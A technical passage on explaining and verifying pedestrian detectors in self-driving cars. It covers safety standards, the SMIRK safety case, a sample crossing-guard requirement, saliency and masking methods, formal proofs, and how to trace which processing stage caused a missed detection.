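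Careless wording can defeat those criteria. Hawkins requires that, where no sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the network must report nothing in more than 99 percent of such frames, or only that it must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99 percent confidence. Abbaspour and colleagues set two limits for a module that checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. The module must be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit permits 1,800 errors and the second permits one, unless the second counts something other than single classifications.

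UL 4600 takes a safety-case approach to autonomous products, particularly self-driving cars. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, covers the machine-learning part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes AMLAS as having six stages and requiring 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. Final testing must use data that had no influence on training.

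### Matching explanation methods to the standards

These documents mostly describe the evidence a developer needs and leave the method open. Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, tried to work out which explanation methods could supply that evidence. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and the three ISO documents and grouped them into seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They then judged whether each of six kinds of method produces a type of output that could satisfy each criterion if engineers applied the method well.

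| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A diagram with arrows from causes to effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | The route from a cause to an outcome | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would change the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A list of inputs ranked by their contribution | 4 | 6 | 9 |
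| Chain-of-causation text | The driving model's written action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | A saliency map, which marks the image regions that most affected the output | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A method scores 2 for a criterion it satisfies, 1 for one it partly satisfies and 0 for one it fails. For each stage, the researchers compared the best of the two causal methods (the first two rows) with the best of the other four:

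gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. The output must contain a directed chain from cause to hazardous behaviour, quantify the effect, control for other factors that vary with the suspected cause, and list the triggering conditions. A structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, so the gap is 62.5 percent of the maximum. The researchers call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30 percent. Incident investigation and data management also meet that threshold, at 50 percent each. Causal methods have no lead at the other four stages.

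The scores are based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between what tends to occur together and what would happen if somebody intervened. In the earlier invented test set, darkness caused the misses, but a ranked list of features could put the crosswalk near the top and still correctly describe what occurs together.

The verdicts are less firm than the percentages suggest. The researchers scored the methods themselves and read "causal" in the standards in Pearl's strict sense. They acknowledge that other readings would favour the causal methods less. They checked that no verdict changes if any one score moves by one step, but a different reading of a clause could move several scores at once. Two of the three data-management criteria are the researchers' own formalisations of what the clauses imply. The rubric also relies on ISO/PAS 8800 for much of its hazard-identification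 stage, although ISO excludes hazard analysis from that document's scope. The researchers plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

### The trial on driving clips

This rubric covers only the type of output, so a diagram whose arrows start from the wrong causes would still get full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore also tested three of the methods on a vision-language-action model, using 1,996 real driving clips. They disturbed the clips in seven ways (brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths, and measured how far the planned path deviated.

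The structural causal model found only three of the seven disturbances. Software built the model's diagram from the data and drew an arrow only where a statistical test detected a dependence. At the strict setting the researchers chose, the diagram connected brightness, darkness and noise to the path deviation in all ten repetitions. Fog was also connected at a looser setting. Rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor were never connected, although they affected the path. The researchers attribute these three missing connections to the statistical test and the sparse data.

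A much simpler method, comparing the clips with and without each disturbance, found all seven. This comparison seems to be stronger evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest when they call it correlational and useful for screening. They applied the disturbances themselves, to the same clips, so the difference in the path is an effect of the disturbance in the ordinary experimental sense, though the comparison doesn't show how the fog affects the steering. Where a tester can change the scene directly, a controlled experiment may be a better first choice than a fitted causal model.

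The researchers had less success working backwards from a failure to its cause. When they tried to identify the active disturbance from signals further along in the system, they were right 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for always naming the most common disturbance. In one clip, a car approached a stop signal slowly under altered brightness, and its planned path was off by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the written reasoning did not change. In the quarter or so of disturbed cases with the largest path deviations, the written reasoning changed 48.4 percent of the time, so an investigator with only the text would have seen no sign of trouble in the rest.

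The trial covered one driving model and did not involve telling pedestrians from stop signs. It still gives a reason to specify how a developer must test an explanation, because naming an approved method would have guaranteed little in this case.

### SMIRK, a specification with numbers

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the researchers call a "safety cage", then rejects detections that differ too much from the training images. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

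| Requirement | Limit | Result with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm |
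| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | About 19 a second at the slowest |

In the fourth row, the system passes the test but fails the written requirement, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. The requirement is that 99 percent of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail. The test allowed 3 percent, and the result was 2.3 percent. The first row's result depends on which images the tester counts. It is 94.4 percent of all images, including those with no pedestrian, and would be 98.0 percent of the images that contain one.

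The safety cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of adult men, which the overall figures don't show. Men, women and children each make up about a third of the images. If the same is true within 50 metres, SMIRK missed about 9 percent of the men at that range, above its own limit of 7 percent. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found that SMIRK met the requirements for them.

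It is unclear why the safety cage rejected the men. The image counts suggest that they were all one simulated figure, either a man in business-casual clothes or a construction worker. If it was the worker, the cage may have rejected him because of his clothing, which would be worrying because it might also reject a crossing guard in a reflective vest. No requirement obliged anyone to find the reason for the rejections. The team rated interpretability as a medium priority, and the models do not explain their outputs.

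The team found one false cue by testing. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing except what a programmer puts there, so the network had few examples of objects that are not people. It could not tell people from simple shapes such as cones until the team added training images with cylinders.

### Is an explanation needed at all?

SMIRK's developers argue from results, as does Waymo when it cites its rate of injuries to pedestrians. The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London argued that developers should likewise show that a system is accurate and reliable in its intended use, and that demanding explanations can lead people to prefer a less accurate system.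 For cars, one could add that a collision is just as harmful whether or not engineers understand the network, and that explanation methods are unreliable. The NVIDIA trial, in which diagnosis was no better than chance, supports the second point.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations that engineers construct after training, but she concludes that developers should build models that people can follow from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the network everywhere would be the network itself. Models that people can follow are easier to build when the inputs are named facts, such as a person's age, than when they are millions of pixels.

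The best argument for explaining a driving network is that outcome tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) describe a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. If its operators knew how training had produced the mistake, they might predict where else the system would make it. London's comparison is also weaker for cars than for medicine, because aspirin stays the same while developers retrain their networks and streets change.

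Practitioners seem to fall between these positions. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification for *The contribution of XAI for the safe development and certification of AI* (2024). They reported that explanation methods can help developers find biases and failures, but expected these methods to contribute little to certification, which depends on complete and correct information about a system.

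The disagreement narrows if engineers treat an explanation as a prediction. Suppose an engineer claims that the network recognises guards by their bodies. If that is true, the network should still label a guard as a pedestrian after someone erases the crosswalk from the image. This check is an outcome test, so London should not object to it, and it covers a situation that the ordinary test images may lack. Rudin's objection remains because the network is as opaque as before, but the developer now has evidence about one cue that matters.

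### A requirement for the crossing guard

The example requirement below follows this approach. Its values are invented, and a real project would have to derive its own from its hazard analysis.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Situation | A person holding a stop paddle, 10 to 50 metres ahead, in daylight, on streets with a speed limit of up to 30 miles an hour |
| Category pair | Pedestrian and stop sign. The network must report both, in one box or two |
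| Permitted evidence | For the pedestrian: body parts and the outline of the body. For the stop sign: the octagon, its colour and its lettering. Surroundings such as crosswalk stripes may shift the scores but must not decide either label |
| Counterfactual test | Five versions of each scene: (a) unchanged; (b) without the crosswalk; (c) without the paddle; (d) with the person replaced by a post; (e) with an equally large edit to bare road |
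| Expected labels | Both in a, b and e; only pedestrian in c; only stop sign in d |
| Threshold | A label counts as present if its score after sigmoid conversion is at least 0.5. All five versions must give the expected labels in each of 299 separate scenes. Removing the crosswalk must not move the score difference for the guard's box by more than 0.5 |
| Stage | Measure at the detection head, after duplicate removal and in the list sent to the planner. Report the first stage at which a label is wrong. Repeat for every new version of the network before release |
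| Record | All images and edits, the network version, the class scores before and after conversion, the labels at each stage, and the name of the tester |
| Failure | Report it to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. The car must not drive past staffed school crossings until that team has approved a remedy |

If the requirement covered only the pedestrian label, a developer could meet it with a network that ignored paddles, and the car might then drive past a guard signaling it to stop. The requirement also limits the design, because a network with a softmax output and a single box for guard and paddle cannot meet it.

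The requirement allows the surroundings some influence because context helps when a person is blurred or half hidden. The limit on the score difference catches a network that keeps the right labels but relies heavily on the stripes. Without that limit, the network could barely pass in every scene and then fail on a street where the guard was slightly harder to see.

Version e, in which the tester edits a bare patch of road, is a control for the traces that image editing leaves. If the labels change there too, the editing method is at fault or the network is too easily disturbed, and version b is weak evidence about crosswalks. A team could avoid the problem by staging the scenes, filming the same guard at a marked crossing and then on an unmarked stretch of the same street, though the light and traffic would differ a little.

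The test needs 299 scenes because a network that failed in 1 percent of such scenes would have just under a 5 percent chance of getting all 299 right (0.99^299). A test with no failures therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This claim holds only for scenes like those in the test, and only if the scenes are separate. Three hundred frames of one guard on one morning count as a single scene. A team that wants to allow one failure needs 473 scenes and must decide this before it starts, because adding scenes after a failure until the figures look right invalidates the 95 percent confidence.

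Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by source, depth and scope, which gives a way to describe what the developer learns from this effort. The source is introspective if the information comes from the process that made the decision, and post-hoc if it was reconstructed from outside. Depth ranges from which cues the system used, through how it used them, to how training led it to use them. The scope can be one decision or the system's general behaviour, such as how it distinguishes two categories. The five versions show which cues matter across many scenes, and partly how the system uses them. This explanation is post-hoc because the tester only changes images and reads the outputs.

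Sheh and Monteath count self-driving cars among public-safety uses, for which they think people need the true reason for a decision and an account of how training produced it. The model requirement meets only part of this standard. Measuring at several stages shows where a label was lost, for example if duplicate removal discarded it, but a wrong label at the detection head could have come from anywhere in the backbone. To meet the full standard, a developer would also have to analyze the network's activations and training images, and test whether that analysis is faithful.

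The record also helps investigators after an accident. The Tempe investigators had the labels for each moment but not the evidence behind them. If the car keeps the class scores for, say, the 30 seconds before a collision, an investigator can see whether the score for pedestrian was close to the top score or far below it. If the car also keeps the images, the investigator can repeat the counterfactual test on them.

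## Finding the image evidence behind the difference

To check a network against a requirement like the one for the crossing guard, engineers need to know which parts of an image raise or lower the class scores. Several methods can identify these parts, but they require very different amounts of computation. Before choosing one, engineers have to decide which output they want to explain.

### Why pedestrian, or why pedestrian rather than stop sign?

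For the invented guard from the first section, the weights give a different answer to each question.

| Feature | Pedestrian score | Stop-sign score | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | +1.20 | −0.60 | +1.8 |
| Red octagon | −0.40 | +2.40 | −2.8 |
| Crosswalk stripes | +1.35 | +0.45 | +0.9 |
| Total | 2.15 | 2.25 | −0.10 |

An explanation of the pedestrian score alone shows that the stripes contributed most, the body slightly less, and the octagon hardly at all. In the difference between the pedestrian and stop-sign scores, the octagon matters most and the stripes least. The octagon puts "stop sign" ahead mainly by raising the stop-sign score, which an explanation of the pedestrian score leaves out.

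A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give an example from a network that classifies traffic signs. They compared a sign whose arrow points straight ahead with "turn right" and then with "turn left". For each comparison, their method picked out the side of the arrow's shaft where the other sign would have its arrowhead. They also argue that safety should determine which alternative the sign is compared with. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, even if the network is closer to making the second mistake.

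The plain question is still useful when the detector discards the guard because the pedestrian score is below the threshold. In that case, the score to explain is the pedestrian score itself.

Applying explanation software to the values after conversion can also change the question by accident. With sigmoid outputs, the result explains "why pedestrian?". With a softmax over two categories, the pedestrian value is the sigmoid of the score difference, so the result explains "why pedestrian rather than stop sign?". Applying the software to the scores before conversion avoids this confusion.

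### Gradient-based maps

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. The simplest gradient map computes this for every pixel. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses the feature maps of a late layer instead. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of map k at position (i, j), and s is the score to explain, the method works as follows:

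1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps.
2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to every activation in them.
3. Average the gradients of each map over its Z positions: a_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: M(i, j) = max(0, Σ a_k A_k(i, j)).
5. Enlarge M to the size of the image and lay it on top.

To explain the score difference, the engineer sets s to the pedestrian score minus the stop-sign score and has to skip the zeroing in step 4. Suppose the detector computes each of the guard's three activations by averaging one feature map over the box. The weights a_k are then proportional to 3.0 for the body, −3.5 for the octagon and 1.0 for the stripes. Setting negative values to zero would erase the paddle, which contributes more to the difference than anything else in the picture. A map that shows positive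 values in one colour and negative values in another keeps the paddle visible.

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, so engineers can run it on a whole test set. But its maps are coarse. A late layer might divide a 640-pixel image into 20 by 20 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a distant guard and paddle could both fit inside one cell.

Grad-CAM can also fail to single out one object. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied it to individual boxes from the detector YOLOv3, and the maps highlighted all objects of similar categories. In that network, Grad-CAM in effect displays a single feature map that serves many boxes. A map for a guard leading a school class across the road would probably cover the children as well.

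One test checked whether the most highlighted pixel lay inside the object's box. It did for 52 percent of detections with Grad-CAM, 73 percent with plain gradients, and 97 percent with the researchers' own masking method. The test assumes that the evidence is inside the object, so a map that highlights a crosswalk would fail even if the network had relied on the crosswalk.

Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes, so the effect of making the stripes slightly fainter may poorly predict the effect of removing them.

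### Masking methods

A more direct approach is to hide part of the image and run the network again. Kim and Joe (2022), in *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, did this with classifiers for vehicles and traffic signs. They divided each 64-by-64-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid, blacked out one cell at a time, and measured how much the activations in the last hidden layer changed. This takes 65 runs per image, including one for the original.

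The distance the activations move has no direction. Covering the guard's legs and covering the paddle could both give large values, although they push the label in opposite directions. If the final layer is linear, an engineer can fix this by using the weights from the first section:

effect of a cell on the score difference = (w_ped − w_stop)·(h − h_masked)

Here h_masked is the list of activations with the cell blacked out. A positive result means that the cell favoured pedestrian.

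Hiding one cell at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the network can recognise a person from either the head or the legs, covering only one of them changes the score little. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore hides many random parts of the image at once. A pixel's value in a RISE map is the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible (*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, 2020).

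RISE was designed for classifiers, which give one list of scores per image. A detector gives many boxes, and they move when parts of the image disappear. D-RISE, the masking method from the 97 percent result above, deals with this by looking for the box most similar to the one it has to explain:

1. Generate random masks on a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, with each cell visible half the time. Enlarge them with soft edges and shift them by random amounts.
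2. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector.
3. Compare every box the detector proposes with the target box. The similarity is the overlap of the two boxes, times the similarity of their class probabilities, times the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. (Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, have no such confidence value, and the method omits it.)
4. Use the highest similarity as the weight of the mask, w_i.
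5. Add up the masks M_i with their weights: H = Σ w_i M_i.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card of the time. Finer masks show more detail, but the method then needs more of them. D-RISE doesn't need access to the network's weights, so a carmaker could use it on a detector whose supplier keeps the design secret.

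Petsiuk and colleagues explained a wrong label by making one map for the true category and another for the predicted one, then subtracting one from the other. In one example, a detector had labelled a television a microwave, and the subtraction showed that the surroundings caused the error. An engineer can do the same with the guard's box, using pedestrian and stop sign as the two categories.

The result is close to an explanation of the score difference but not identical, because D-RISE compares class probabilities and box positions, not the scores before conversion. If those scores are available, an engineer can record the score difference d for the best-matching box under each mask and compute, for each pixel:

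effect = average d with the pixel visible − average d with the pixel hidden

For the invented guard, masks that hid each feature completely and independently would give +1.8, −2.8 and +0.9 again. In a real network the features interact, so the numbers would not add up exactly. Some masks will also hide so much of the guard that no matching box remains. Recording a difference of zero in those cases would be wrong, because zero means the labels tied. With a two-stage detector, the engineer can usually avoid this problem by supplying a fixed box to classify. With other detectors, the engineer should report separately how often the box disappeared.

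D-RISE can also explain an object the detector missed, because the target box does not have to come from the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a box around an undetected backpack and found the network still responded to its straps. If a detector reports only a stop sign, an engineer can draw a box around the guard and label it pedestrian. A map that highlights the body suggests the network computed useful features and lost the label later, perhaps during duplicate removal. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network has probably not learned those features.

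Masked images don't look like real streets, so the detector may be reacting partly to the masks. A map also shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights the paddle, the network might be using the paddle's colour, its corners or the word STOP. To find out which, an engineer has to change one of these features while keeping the others the same.

### Counterfactual edits

The crudest edit is to paste the guard onto a plain background. If the pedestrian score drops, the surroundings probably matter, but the edit doesn't show which part of them, and the drop could also come from how unusual a person on a plain background looks. Painting over only the stripes, with asphalt copied from the same street, is a more specific test.

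*Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes a study in which removing a pedestrian from an intersection changed a driving model's command from "Stop" to "Go". The changed command shows that the model stopped because of the pedestrian, but not how it recognised one. For the guard, the engineer should therefore record both class scores before and after each edit and compare the differences.

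The table below shows how the invented network responds to four versions of the scene from the example requirement. Each edit is assumed to set one feature's activation to zero and leave the other two unchanged.

| Version | Pedestrian score | Stop-sign score | Score difference | Pedestrian after sigmoid | Stop sign after sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.15 | 2.25 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
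| Without the crosswalk | 0.80 | 1.80 | −1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Without the paddle | 2.55 | −0.15 | +2.70 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Person replaced by a post | 0.95 | 2.85 | −1.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Suppose the car's detector reports only labels that score at least 0.70. Without the crosswalk, the pedestrian label's score falls to 0.69, so the detector doesn't report it. The planner then receives a stop sign and no person, although the guard looks the same.

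In the last row, a post replaces the guard and the pedestrian label still scores 0.72, so the detector makes the opposite error and reports a person who isn't there. In this scene the stripes contribute more to the pedestrian score than the guard does.

The example requirement used a lower threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the network keeps both labels when the crosswalk disappears, but it still fails because the score difference changes by 0.90, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. It also fails the version with the post, where only the stop-sign label should remain. It passes the version without the paddle.

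In practice, removing the stripes may also change the activations that respond to the guard's legs, so the requirement includes a control edit to bare road.

Manual edits test only the cues that somebody already suspects. Generative models can search for others. A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a code, into an image, and z₀ is the code that reproduces the original scene. The software looks for a nearby code whose image gets a different label. One way to write this search for the score difference d is to minimise

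max(0, m − d(G(z))) + λ‖z − z₀‖²

The first term is zero once pedestrian leads by the margin m. The second grows as the code moves away from the original, and λ sets its weight. For the guard, where d is −0.10 and m is 0.5, the search would look for a small change to the scene that puts pedestrian clearly ahead.

STEEX and OCTET, two methods from Valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the French car supplier Valeo, search in roughly this way. STEEX changes the style of a driving scene but keeps its layout, while OCTET can also change where objects are, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021, since updated). STEEX might therefore repaint the paddle or fade the stripes, but only OCTET could move the guard off the crosswalk. Both were developed to explain driving decisions, so an engineer would have to replace the decision with the detector's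 score difference. Each search also takes many passes through both the generator and the network.

Searches like these can flip the label without producing a useful explanation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, images altered just enough to fool a network. If the software may change any pixel, the smallest edit that flips the label may be faint noise that means nothing to a person. A generator helps because it mostly produces recognisable street scenes, but it may change several things at once. It is also limited by its training data. If nearly all the guards in those images stand on crosswalks, it may be unable to draw a convincing guard without a crosswalk.

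### From one image to a finding about the network

A single edited image shows what the network did in one scene. To claim that the network relies on crosswalks, engineers must repeat the edit on many scenes. They should choose the groups of scenes and the edit before they see any results, and each scene should come from a separate place or occasion. The following results are invented.

| Group | Scenes | Median fall in score difference without the crosswalk | Fall exceeded in one scene in ten | Scenes where the pedestrian label disappeared |
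|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Crossing guards | 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 18 |

Here the stripes matter little for most people but a great deal for guards, a difference that an average over all pedestrians would hide. Because the 18 lost labels come from 100 scenes, the true share for guards could be anywhere from about 11 to 27 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

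Each edited scene is compared with its own original, so darkness or rain cannot explain the change unless it interacts with the edit. The earlier comparison between people near crosswalks and people elsewhere did not control for these conditions.

Saliency maps can also be combined across images. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped, resized and averaged the maps for every detection in a category. For people, the detectors relied most on the upper body. If a car's detector does the same, a guard who holds the paddle in front of the chest may cover the most useful evidence. The average map for sinks was bright above the sink, where the tap usually is, because the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

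The researchers also added a coloured dot to the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images. The resulting detector's average map had a bright spot in that corner. A shortcut that affects only a few images is less likely to show up in an average, so they also sorted the maps into clusters. They found no suspicious clusters in their ordinary data, although an earlier study had used clustering to find that a classifier relied on a watermark.

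Comparing the maps of different groups is harder than it looks. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) made D-RISE maps for 300 pedestrians from each of PIE and JAAD, two datasets filmed from moving cars. The detector was YOLOv8s, trained on everyday photographs and not adapted to driving. With 2,000 masks and five repetitions per pedestrian, the maps required six million detector runs on one graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

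Florez-Zela then blacked out pixels, starting with the most highlighted, and recorded how quickly the detector lost the person. The result is the area under the curve of detection strength as pixels are removed, and a smaller area should mean a better map. The area rose from 0.083 for the least confident detections to 0.200 for the most confident in PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in JAAD. A strong detection starts from a higher value, so its curve tends to enclose a larger area even if the map is just as good. The larger areas therefore don't by themselves show that confident detections get worse maps. The area's correlation with initial strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD.

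When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the area was still larger in PIE by 0.034 to 0.048 for detections of medium strength. There was no statistically reliable gap for the weakest and strongest detections. The maps therefore seem to have been somewhat less accurate for PIE, even though the detector and settings were the same. An engineer who has checked the maps in one city should check them again in the next, using methods described in a later section. Comparing guards with ordinary pedestrians also requires matching detections by strength.

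Florez-Zela also cropped each image to about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box. This saves computing time and keeps the test from deleting mostly background, but a map of the crop cannot show a cue outside it, such as a school sign further down the street.

### Explanations with a proof

Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, proves a statement about every image within a defined range, whereas the methods above test particular images. Given a picture of a stop sign and the alternative label "60 km/h", it selects a set of pixels and proves that changing them by up to a fixed amount, in any combination, cannot make the 60 km/h score as high as the stop-sign score.

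ViTaX first ranks the pixels by how strongly a small change in each affects the score of the alternative, here a 60 km/h sign. A solver, a program that computes bounds on the network's outputs, then checks a group of top-ranked pixels. If the lowest possible stop-sign score stays above the highest possible 60 km/h score, ViTaX tries a larger group. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. Each check halves the remaining range, so a 28-by-28-pixel image needs about ten checks.

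The traffic-sign network was very small by driving standards. It took images of that size, had one convolutional layer, and classified 85.35 percent of signs correctly. Wang and colleagues allowed each selected pixel to change by about a tenth of the brightness range. The average set contained about 31 pixels. Each explanation took 47 seconds, compared with 1,536 seconds for VeriX, an earlier method that considers all alternatives at once.

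Wang and colleagues present the small sets as an advantage because they are easy to read, but a small set also means that the proof covers very little of the image. If the solver computes only approximate bounds, the search may stop because the bounds are too loose rather than because the network would change its answer. The proof also applies to only one image and one alternative label, so the network could still choose a third label.

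ViTaX's check compares the lowest value of one score with the highest value of the other, but these two values may never occur together. Suppose that changes in brightness move the stop-sign score between 2.0 and 3.0 and the pedestrian score between 1.5 and 2.5, always in step. The stop-sign score is then always 0.5 higher, but the check fails because 2.0 is less than 2.5. Computing bounds on the difference between the scores would avoid this.

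Wang and colleagues also tested larger networks, with up to 693,802 parameters, but only on handwritten digits and with ten images per network. Each explanation took 55 to 67 seconds. They used a different solver, CP-Star, which they attribute to *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025). The method in that paper samples random changes to the image and calculates bounds that, with a stated confidence, hold for at least a stated share of such changes. The guarantee for the larger networks is therefore presumably probabilistic, and a rare harmful change could fall outside the bounds.

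Hashemi and colleagues applied their method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, which they say exact methods cannot handle. Their results show which pixels would keep their labels under the allowed changes, but do not identify the image cues that produced those labels. ViTaX has not been tested on a detector or on pedestrians. The largest images in its published tests had 6,084 pixels, while the detector in Florez-Zela's study takes images with 409,600. The traffic-sign proofs also allow brightness to change by only a tenth of its range, and removing a crosswalk changes it much more because dark asphalt replaces white paint.

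## Finding the stage of processing where the difference arises

The methods in the previous section connect pixels to class scores without examining the steps in between. They can show that a detector relies on crosswalk stripes, but an engineer correcting a wrong label also needs to know which stage caused the error. Suppose a crossing guard holding a stop paddle stands in the road, and the planner receives a stop sign but no person. If the network never learned to recognise people behind paddles, it needs more training images of guards. If it gave both labels high scores and duplicate removal deleted the person, new images would not help, and the engineer should change that step instead. The tracker may also have attached the paddle's label to the guard. A planner can also misuse a correct list of objects, as happened with a cyclist in a case described later.

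### Comparing recorded outputs first

Engineers can often find the faulty part of the system without examining the network's internal workings, because each part passes an output to the next. They compare these outputs, in order, with what was on the road, and start investigating at the first one that is wrong.

| Output | Question for the crossing guard | What to change if the first error is here |
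|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Is the guard visible? | The sensors or their position |
| Proposed boxes | Does any box fit the guard? | The training data or the layers that propose boxes |
| Class scores | Do both labels pass the threshold? | The training data, the network or the threshold |
| List after duplicate removal | Are both labels still there? | The filter |
| Tracks | Does the guard keep one identity and a steady label? | The tracker |
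| Predicted paths | Does the forecast allow for the guard to walk? | The prediction module |
| Chosen path | Does the car wait? | The planner |

The invented guard from the first section scored 0.896 for pedestrian and 0.905 for stop sign after sigmoid conversion. If the log contains a well-placed box with both scores, followed by a list with only the stop sign, the error arose in duplicate removal.

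There may be a second fault further along. To check, the engineer corrects the wrong output by hand, feeds it to the next part and reruns everything after it. If the planner now waits for the guard, the first fault explains the behaviour. Otherwise, a later part is also faulty. The replay is reliable only for a short time, because once the car brakes, its cameras would soon see something different from the recorded images. From then on, the engineer needs a simulator.

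An early error can also be harmless. If the camera network misses the guard but the lidar network detects her, sensor fusion may still put a person on the list.

### What the car has to log

Investigators can repeat this comparison after an incident only if the car has stored the following:

- the sensor data, with the time of each recording
- the version of every network, and the thresholds and other settings in use
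- the proposed boxes, before and after the network adjusts their position, with all class scores before conversion
- the list after duplicate removal, and for each deleted box, the box that displaced it
- the tracks, with the box that the tracker matched to each one in every frame
- the predicted paths, the chosen path and the alternatives that the planner rejected
- the steering and braking commands, and any messages to or from a human, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin

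The boxes can take up a lot of space. For a 640-by-480-pixel image, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN proposes 1,000 boxes and the one-stage detector RetinaNet 163,206, according to *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022). At four bytes per number, a box with eight coordinates (four before the adjustment and four after) and ten class scores would take up 72 bytes. If seven cameras each record 20 images a second, 30 seconds of boxes would take up about 0.3 gigabytes for Faster R-CNN and 49 for RetinaNet. A developer could save space by keeping only boxes with fairly high scores, but would then lose the ones investigators need when the detector missed somebody completely.

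Another option is to store the images and the exact version of the network, and recompute the rest later. The recomputed scores may differ slightly from the originals, for instance because the car compressed the images before storing them. If the score difference is as small as the guard's −0.10, that could change the top label.

### Five ways to miss an object

Miller and colleagues used boxes and scores of this kind to find out why detectors miss objects. For each missed object, their procedure asks whether any adjusted box overlapped it by at least 0.5, on the overlap measure from the first section. If so, it checks the class scores of those boxes:

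1. If the correct category scored at least 0.3, the network had found the object and duplicate removal deleted it.
2. If only a wrong category reached 0.3, the network confused the two.
3. If no category reached 0.3, the network treated the object as background.

If no adjusted box fitted, the procedure checks the original proposals. Either one of them had fitted and the network moved it away, or none had fitted. The table gives the share of misses due to each cause on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

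| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed box fitted | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The network moved a fitting box away | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Object treated as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Object confused with another category | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Correct detection deleted as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Confusion between categories caused only about a tenth of the misses. For most missed objects, a useful explanation would therefore show why the network classified the object as background rather than as a pedestrian. Comparing the pedestrian score with the stop-sign score would not show this.

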